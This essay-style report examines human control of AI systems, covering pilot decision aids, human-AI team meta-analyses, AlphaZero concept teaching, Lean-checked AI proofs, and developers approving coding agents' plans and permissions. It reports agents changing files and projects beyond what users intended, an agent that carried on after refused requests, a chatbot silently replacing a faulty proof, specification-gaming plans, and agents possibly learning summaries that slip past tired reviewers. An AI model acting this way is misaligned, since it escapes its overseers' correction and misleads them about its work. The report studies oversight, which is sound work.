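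*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a comparison can include. Its planning method scores each plan on four criteria that grid operators use in practice: the heaviest load on any line if a single component fails, how far the plan departs from the grid's normal layout, how long the grid stays out of that layout, and how many switching actions the plan needs. An operator can therefore see when she is accepting a slightly higher load in return for fewer switching actions, whereas the air traffic controller who received a proposed detour in half a minute could not see what trade-offs it made.

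The time available also makes a difference. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a "last time to decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If a line will overload at 15:00 and the switching takes 20 minutes, the operator has to start by 14:40. She has hours to compare alternatives if a plan arrives the evening before, but no real choice if it arrives at 14:38, however well it presents the evidence.

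GridOptions is still only partly evaluative. Operators choose among complete plans that the software has written. An operator with a better idea can't test it in the tool, just as Miller's doctor couldn't test pneumonia if the system only discussed heart failure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest, as a future improvement, letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the software's. They also say that the tool needs to show how uncertain its results are. They expect the choice of plans to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, but they report no measurements of how operators use the tool.

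### Pairs compared with the better of the two

The pilots' overreliance is part of a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

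In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their comparison for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and they found the same pattern.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Pairs against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pairs against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
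| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |
| Effect of dividing the work | Not significant | Larger gains on both comparisons |

Only 54 of the newer experiments tested the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on far less evidence than the 0.53. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

The newer, favorable result on explanations can't show whether they improve control. If an AI system is better than the people using it, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept its mistakes. The researchers also treat this finding as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Dividing the work is more promising, since it was associated with better results on both comparisons. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had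 assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance.

In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). For example, one set of experiments used two AI systems that were each right 73% of the time on their own. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better are also better at telling when to trust their own judgement. This would explain why the pilots who had worked out their own options were the ones who noticed the problem with Hanover.

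These analyses measure performance rather than control. A person who approves everything a better AI system recommends will match its score while controlling nothing. Another may lower the score by overruling the system for reasons that weren't scored, such as a passenger's wishes. The losses do undermine a common defence of human oversight, that having a person check the AI's output will make the result at least as good as the AI's own.

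### Building common ground before the proposal

The pilots who got the most from a recommendation already had a view of their own. In the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots who had both kinds of support used the recommendation to confirm an airport they had in mind. If the system had recommended a different airport, they would have had a reason to recheck their choice. A pilot who first sees the airports alongside the recommendation has no view of her own to compare it with, and a later explanation may not give her one.

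This suggests that building common ground before a proposal may support human control more than explaining the proposal afterward. But continuous support built common ground mostly in one direction. The pilot learned how the system rated the airports, while the system had no record of what she had noticed or planned. She gained something closer to situation awareness than to common ground.

The controls for editing criteria came closer to a two-way exchange. A pilot who thought a criterion was unimportant could relax or remove it and see how the ranking changed, so pilots could express disagreement as a correction the system could use. But some pilots relaxed criteria until their favourite airport ranked first, then treated the agreement they had produced as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get the ranking to match his choice however he set the criteria, and he reconsidered, which was probably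 a better use of the feature.

Several pilots suggested that the system should hold back its recommendation until they had decided. One compared this to good practice between colleagues, since a first officer is likely to agree with a captain who names an airport first. Other experiments have found that making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces overreliance, although people dislike it. Pilots might be more willing to give their criteria first, which would also tell the system what they want before it ranks the options.

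Pilots may come to rely too much on the advice as they get used to it. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people made 50 decisions with AI advice, and their overreliance grew over time, even when they spread the work over ten short sessions. The pilots used continuous support for only about an hour. After a year of flights on which the hints were right, they might stop forming their own view and just look for the airport with no red beside it.

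Pilots' preparation also goes out of date. The pilots with the failed engine spent several minutes securing it, during which the aircraft moved so far that they had to get their bearings again. When Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing nearby, which did not help them choose a convenient airport near their destination. In both cases, the benefits of continuous support were harder to see. A system that showed what had changed since the pilot last looked would let her update her plan rather than encourage her to drop it, as a new recommendation would.

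## When the AI knows something no human knows: chess concepts and machine-written proofs

The pilots who missed the traffic at Hanover would have understood the problem at once if somebody had mentioned it. But an AI system can also act on knowledge that no person has yet, so nobody can point it out. In chess, researchers have tried to teach grandmasters what a program discovered by itself. In mathematics, a computer can now confirm that a proof is valid even if no one understands it.

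### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that the program knew and people didn't.

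AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by a vector v, so that the product v·z measures how strongly a position shows the concept. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before it moves, and it rejects most of them. The researchers looked for a vector on which the chosen line scored at least as high as a rejected line at every step:

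minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ comes from the chosen line and zₜ⁻ from the rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small strips out irrelevant ones. A plan can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and in that case the inequality reverses. (As written, a vector of zeros would pass too, so the working method presumably requires a margin.)

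Unknown concepts have no labels to check against, so the researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For a standard set of strategy puzzles, the inequality held for about 92% of the positions set aside for testing. Shifting the network's numbers along one of these vectors could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the vectors influence its moves and don't just describe them.

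To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting vectors for two properties:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, studied positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers then tested it on other examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
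- **Novelty.** The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and measured how well the network's representations of each set could reconstruct the vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The grandmasters therefore saw concepts that were unusually easy to teach, at least to another copy of the program. The 97.6% figure doesn't mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many candidates may have been noise or applied to only one position. The novelty filter can show that an idea is poorly represented in human games, but not that no grandmaster has ever thought of it.

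### Teaching four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and main calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
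| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

(Schut and colleagues report the percentages without saying which player is which. The counts follow from the number of puzzles.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse. The new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned something general, such as that AlphaZero's answer was rarely the natural move. The researchers had controlled for this with the student network by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The 2023 paper uses the word "show" to describe the evidence for an improvement,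 while the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), more accurately uses "suggest".

The players' comments somewhat strengthen the case that they learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn would attack it, then retreated it to that same square. This drew the pawn forward and weakened the shelter of Black's king. The grandmaster called this "clever" after seeing it. He or she had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept beforehand, and solved two of the four new ones afterward.

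Another concept involved valuing space over material. One player found AlphaZero's move in the first test but missed part of the idea behind it. In the final test, the same player rejected a pawn advance because a rook move would help Black keep its extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that move put the rook on a bad square. The player had apparently not learned to weigh space against material as AlphaZero did.

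None of these concepts has a name. Schut and colleagues say that labels would oversimplify them, and describe one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. Without a label like "the ice skater" in the tangram tasks, two grandmasters who had studied the same concept would struggle to tell each other which one they were using. AlphaZero received no information about what the players had understood. The players gained some ability to predict its moves, but still got only 24 out of 52 right. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that they could find out why their ideas fail.

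Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. The researchers attributed this to overthinking and the pull of familiar strategies, but it may sometimes have been good judgement. AlphaZero calculates as if both sides will play perfectly, and it takes no account of how long a game lasts. People get tired, so they often prefer a slightly worse move that leaves less room for mistakes. A move that begins a long, delicate manoeuvre may be a bad proposal for a player who has to finish it herself, but she can refuse it for that reason only if she knows roughly what the plan will require.

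However, learning a concept doesn't show that it is sound. The study treated AlphaZero's move as correct by definition, so the players would also have learned any mistakes it made.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, people can establish that an AI system's result is correct without learning how it works. They do this with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Someone writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, and the computer checks that every step follows by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n). The check fails if a step is missing, unless the proof uses a keyword that marks the gap or an added assumption, and both are easy to search for.

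Proof assistants became attractive partly because human checking has limits. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

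On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of these. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

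A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. One of the three had a sign error that broke its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean catches sign errors that a tired referee may miss.

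Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose a mathematician asks whether there are natural numbers x, y and z with x³ + y³ = z³. She counts from 1, so the answer to her question is no. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so an AI system could prove that the answer is yes by setting all three to 0. The proof would be valid, and Lean would accept it. The term "natural number" would have caused the same problem here as "inactive" did for Marta.

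The check also applies only to the Lean proof, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty proof:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1

The faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

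Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September, OpenAI had announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and it published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker claim. For another bound, both the formula and the argument behind it are different. Bastounis and colleagues argue that nobody can infer from the Lean proof that the paper is right, though they accept that Lean has confirmed the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong.

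Such mismatches are unsurprising if an AI system revises its Lean proof until the computer accepts it, because the computer accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it follows the written one. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be studying an argument that no one has checked.

### How mathematicians responded

Most of the criticism has been about understanding. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a lecture at Caltech that solving problems is only a means to broader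 ends, and that blindly optimising for it now harms mathematics.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to science centred on human understanding, according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*.

Reactions to the 722 manuscripts varied more. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed a new era. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which would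 help people judge how far to trust its unchecked proofs.

Expert attention is scarce even for proofs that have been checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that he told a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

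In a later announcement, on 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders were given no explanation of the result and no way to check it, so they have to rely on the company's word, and later perhaps on the committee's.

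### Learning what the system knows, or checking what it did

These mathematicians are mostly defending their discipline, not proposing a theory of control. But their dispute fits two views of what control requires when an AI system knows more than people do. On the learning view, people control such a system only if they come to know what it knows. On the checking view, they need only a check they trust, against a specification they understand. (A specification is a precise statement of what the result has to satisfy.)

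Checking, like a power switch, doesn't depend on the AI system's cooperation, because Lean gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof and whatever they say about it. Checking also takes people much less effort than learning, since a mathematician can accept or reject a theorem after reading the statement and its definitions, even if the proof would take her years. The chess study suggests that learning is slower, since four of the world's best players made modest progress on a few carefully selected ideas.

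But the checking view still requires common ground about the specification. The person has to know what the formal statement means, and it has to mean what she intended. For the Navier–Stokes problem, people had settled most of this beforehand, because the question had been a published prize problem since 2000 and mathematicians share a library of definitions in Lean. In such a case, the common ground is largely among people, as it is with a lift button.

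It is less secure when an AI system writes the formal statement. If the mathematician with the three cubes had seen "x = y = z = 0" next to the result, she would have noticed the mismatch and asked for positive numbers. That exchange would have grounded one term, but she still would not have understood the rest of the proof.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But this result is about all possible texts, and people can usually settle one ambiguous word by asking what the author meant.

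Some of the 722 manuscripts may address questions that no human posed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI didn't respond to *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, there was no human intention for the formal statements to match, and somebody has to decide afterwards whether the questions were worth answering.

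A successful check gives people enough control to accept a theorem, use it and build on it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented an earlier batch of results, says that the company's staff take responsibility for the proofs' correctness, though a model generated the arguments. That seems fair even if they don't follow the proofs, as long as they understand the theorem statements and know what Lean guarantees.

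People do need to follow a proof to change it. A mathematician who wants to prove the same theorem under weaker assumptions can't tell which steps would still hold just from knowing that Lean accepted the proof. She can ask the system for another proof, but she can't direct the work as she could if she understood the argument. Lean makes a proof's reasons testable but not available to her, so it satisfies only half of what Lumbroso calls epistemic oversight.

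The checking view is therefore right about how to establish whether a theorem is true, and the learning view about people who have to continue the work themselves, such as a grandmaster partway through AlphaZero's plan or a mathematician adapting a proof.

### Proposals without a formal specification

Most proposals aren't theorems, but some of their requirements can still be made precise. Marta could have required the agent not to archive any account whose owner was on the staff list, and a simple program could have checked the plan against that list. The program wouldn't have checked whether a former colleague's account still received client messages, because nobody had written that down as a requirement.

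A longer specification may still allow a plan that people would reject. People who only want to know whether a theorem is true don't mind how a proof reaches its conclusion, but they usually do mind how a plan reaches its goal. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to ensure that no one waits more than four hours in the emergency department. A plan could meet the target by moving patients to a corridor after three hours and fifty minutes. The managers could ban this, but only because they can imagine it. If the system knows things about the hospital that nobody else knows, it may find ways to meet the written requirements that nobody thought to rule out. Checking a plan against its specification therefore becomes a weaker safeguard as the gap in knowledge grows, unless the specification covers everything that people care about.

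Experiments can replace proofs in some cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. If an AI system proposed a drug for reasons no one understood, researchers could still run a trial and compare deaths and side effects with those of an existing treatment. They would again need common ground about a specification, in this case which outcomes matter. A trial gives weaker assurance than a proof checked in Lean, because it covers only the patients and outcomes that researchers measured. Trials also work only for decisions that people can repeat and stop.

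A city can't rebuild its port repeatedly to test an AI system's design. The council can test parts of the plan and build it in stages, but for the rest it needs to learn something from the system, though not everything. It could ask how the plan would affect people who live nearby, which assumptions it depends on, and what early sign would show that one of them was wrong. Councillors could judge the answers by their own priorities, even if the calculations behind the design remained as obscure to them as AlphaZero's.

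## Developers approving the plans and actions of coding agents

Software developers can check an AI system's work by testing its code against written requirements, and they can discuss its plan with it before it changes anything. Many also approve its actions throughout the day, so their work shows how approval changes once it becomes routine.

### From a short instruction to finished code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model selects an action, the program carries it out, and the model uses the result to select the next one. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. The program's settings determine which actions need a person's permission.

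Suppose Helen, a developer at an online shop, asks an agent to "make the checkout page faster". The agent finds that the page looks up every price in a database. It plans to keep a copy of the prices and refresh the copy once an hour. The page would load sooner, but customers could see prices that were up to an hour old. (Helen and the shop are made up.) She can step in at five points:

| Point | What Helen can see | How she can correct the agent | What refusing does |
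| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the task | The agent's settings and standing instructions | Add a rule, such as "always show current prices" | Blocks certain commands or folders |
| Plan | The steps the agent proposes | Question a step or change it | Stops the plan before any code changes |
| Permission request | One command or edit | Say what to do instead | Stops that action, though the agent may try another route |
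| Run | A log of actions and the model's stated reasoning | Interrupt and redirect it | Stops the run, perhaps with the work half done |
| Review | Test results and the diff, which marks every line added or removed | Ask for changes or make them herself | Keeps the new code out of the product |

Helen has the best chance of noticing the hourly refresh when she reads the plan, because the plan mentions it in plain words. A later permission request may name only the file that the agent wants to edit, and the diff may show the hour as 3600, its length in seconds.

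In a team, the author usually submits the finished change as a pull request, a request for colleagues to review it before it is added to the shared code.

### Agreeing on a plan

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight work:

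- **A priori control:** setting limits and giving standing instructions before the task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings alone.
- **Co-planning:** working out the goal and the plan with the agent before it starts.
- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

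Dhanorkar and colleagues describe co-planning as a way for developers and agents to establish common ground. In one version, the agent drafts a plan and the developer questions it, for instance asking why the code needs two classes. The agent then revises the plan and the developer reads it again. When an agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and gave it to the agent as a guide. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, a draft plan demonstrates how the agent has interpreted the request, which is much better evidence of understanding than the agent saying that it understands.

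Developers also split a job into small pieces that they can test separately. This mainly reduces how much common ground they need with the agent, because it leaves the agent fewer decisions to make by itself. One developer learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a larger job. The agent made an important technical decision in one part of the project, then decided differently in another part hours later.

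Developers find it hard to know how much to tell an agent. One developer imagined telling an agent to plan a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might just add T to the route, when the developer wanted a setting for how long the break would last. Another told agents to use Python even though this seemed obvious. Two programmers could infer much of this from each other's training, but developers don't always know in advance what an agent will assume.

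Agreeing on a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Several developers nevertheless treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code. Most developers rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because their small tasks finished quickly. One tried to redirect an agent halfway through a task, but this didn't work, so the developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again.

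Developers used other shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Others read every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Even a small fix could mean reading everything again, since the agent might have changed something else too.

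These interviews show what experienced users do with agents, but not whether co-planning prevents mistakes. The researchers also didn't test whether a developer and an agent interpreted an agreed plan in the same way. The developers mostly worked at well-funded companies and gave agents fairly small tasks, so longer tasks may well require more monitoring.

### What people check before granting permission

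Many agents ask for permission again after the developer has accepted a plan. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Only 48% said they read requests carefully. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about a third said they skimmed requests, 32% checked which file the request named, 25% looked at the command or title, and 21% approved by default. Requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges made 77% pay more attention, and unexpected requests made 64% do so. Almost everyone was more willing to let an agent read something than change it, and 62% would never give it access to sensitive data.

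These are sensible ways to spot a dangerous action, but they wouldn't help Helen much. The agent wants to edit the checkout code, which is what she expects, and the file contains no secrets. Nothing in the request would make her think about old prices.

People also check less as the requests become familiar. A third of respondents said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would test the result and release it without reading anything. Forty-two percent of respondents sometimes skipped some or all of the agent's stated reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information to read.

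The survey may overstate how well people oversee agents. In it, 73% of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and didn't watch people making decisions.

A coding agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. Settings can limit which folders an agent may enter, but they usually can't specify which changes would serve the user's purpose.

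A refusal can be just as unclear. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to the agent reading that file or to any approach that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users specify which they mean. The air traffic controller who rejects a proposed route with only a "no" also leaves it unclear what they object to.

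Ting Yan tested approval directly in an experiment where 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. It compared approving each action, leaving the review to another model, and writing rules in advance. The users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because someone explicitly approved them when asked.

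### What approval demands of memory and attention

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such failures are predictable. To judge a single action properly, users have to remember the goal, know where the agent is in its plan and what it has already done, and foresee where the action could lead. This information is scattered across logs, files and reasoning traces, and new material appears faster than they can read it. Users also have their own work to do. As requests pile up, they therefore fall back on quick judgements.

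Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a system takes over, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A developer who only approves code gets less practice at writing it, and may become worse at recognising bad code.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If an AI company treats approval as a sign of success and trains agents on it, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept even when the work doesn't deserve approval. The researchers present this as a possibility, based on known problems such as chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

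The evidence for the argument is uneven. Research on automation gives good reason to expect lapses of attention. But one of the studies the paper cites on declining skill recorded reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a very different task from approving code. In a more relevant study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues describe, students with coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues also rely heavily on the Microsoft interviews, which Passi helped to analyse, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

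Approval rates alone don't settle the matter either. According to Anthropic, users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. That may sound careless, but if 93% of the requests were appropriate, a perfect supervisor would approve the same share. The useful comparison is between

P(approve | the action is wrong) and P(approve | the action is right).

If the two are nearly equal, approval does little to filter out mistakes. Yan's experiment is more informative than the 93% figure because it included actions that people should have stopped.

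One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results of a search engine but authorise the actions of an agent. That difference is real, but developers are already adapting by checking the plan, the tests or the file name instead of everything. It is unclear how many serious mistakes these shortcuts catch.

### More code than people can review

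Even if developers carefully checked their agents' work, their colleagues would still have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
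| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the percentages cover the same periods as the volumes, then for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that a person reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody reviewed increased ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

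Approvals without any comment roughly doubled and accounted for most of the reviewers' extra load. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the approval gives the author no evidence of what the reviewer understood. However, AI-written code received about 9% more human comments than other code and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, so reviewers weren't simply letting it through.

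Public code shows a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research and development projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got a human review throughout the period. The rate for those with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

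In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 24 developers with heavy review loads described how they were coping, and the paper warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, found that communication changed most when AI-written changes arrived without context, repeated a tool's output or seemed to have nobody accountable for them.

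This last complaint shows how an uninformed approval affects other people. A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can normally ask the colleague why it works that way. But if Helen approved the price change without noticing the hourly refresh, she can't explain the refresh to her reviewer. Because she lacks common ground with the agent, she and her reviewer also have less common ground.

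### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to make approval more informed. They differ in what they make common and in what they can miss:

| Remedy | What it can make common | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated interpretations | What the agent takes the request to mean | An assumption that the agent doesn't state |
| Reviewable plans | The intended steps and the reasons for them | Departures from the plan |
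| Batch review | The combined result of related actions | A mistake that does harm before the batch ends |
| AI-assisted review | Possible faults and where to look for them | Facts that neither the agent nor the AI reviewer has |
| Fewer, better placed approvals | Which decisions the person wants to keep | An important decision that looked routine |

**Stated interpretations.** *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) argues that agents should show their assumptions while users can still correct them. In its example, a user in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether a daytime flight from LaGuardia for under $400 would suit her. She replies that JFK, which is further away, is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent revises its criteria and asks her to confirm them, so both now have the same working definition of "convenient".

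SPEAR stands for specification (what the user wants), process (when the agent should act or ask), evaluation (how the user judges the result), adaptation (what the agent carries forward) and recalibration (how the user adjusts their trust). Agreeing on the goal isn't enough, as a second example shows. The company account has expired, so the agent pays for a flight with the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The user authorised the booking but did not choose how to pay. Long and Chilton present these ideas in a position paper and do not test them on users.

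*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Sidecar, a tool that sits beside a working agent and lists decisions that the user's instruction left open. Sixteen people each completed one task with Sidecar and one without, either building a small web tool or making video clips. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35% without it. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work.

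Sidecar increased users' mental workload, especially when its suggestions looked too far ahead. The study's surveys, activity logs and interviews can't show whether the finished work came closer to what people wanted. Sidecar also creates less common ground than it may seem to, because the agent doesn't learn that a user has read and accepted one of its decisions unless she tells it.

Training a model to ask for clarification helps only when the model detects that something is unclear. But an agent can state its interpretation even when it detects nothing to ask about, for example by writing "Prices on the page may be up to an hour old."

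**Reviewable plans.** Developers' accounts suggest that plans help, but there is little evidence that plans improve results. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spoil everything after it. This preference doesn't show how many errors people catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. Comparing the plan with the log in the same way could show when the agent had departed from the plan, so the developer wouldn't have to trust that the agent had followed it.

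**Batch review.** Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. Helen could see the stored prices and the refresh time side by side, instead of approving two harmless-looking edits ten minutes apart. They base their argument on earlier research into fatigue and don't test it in the paper. Batch review makes most sense when no change takes effect until she has reviewed the whole batch, because an early mistake then wastes only time.

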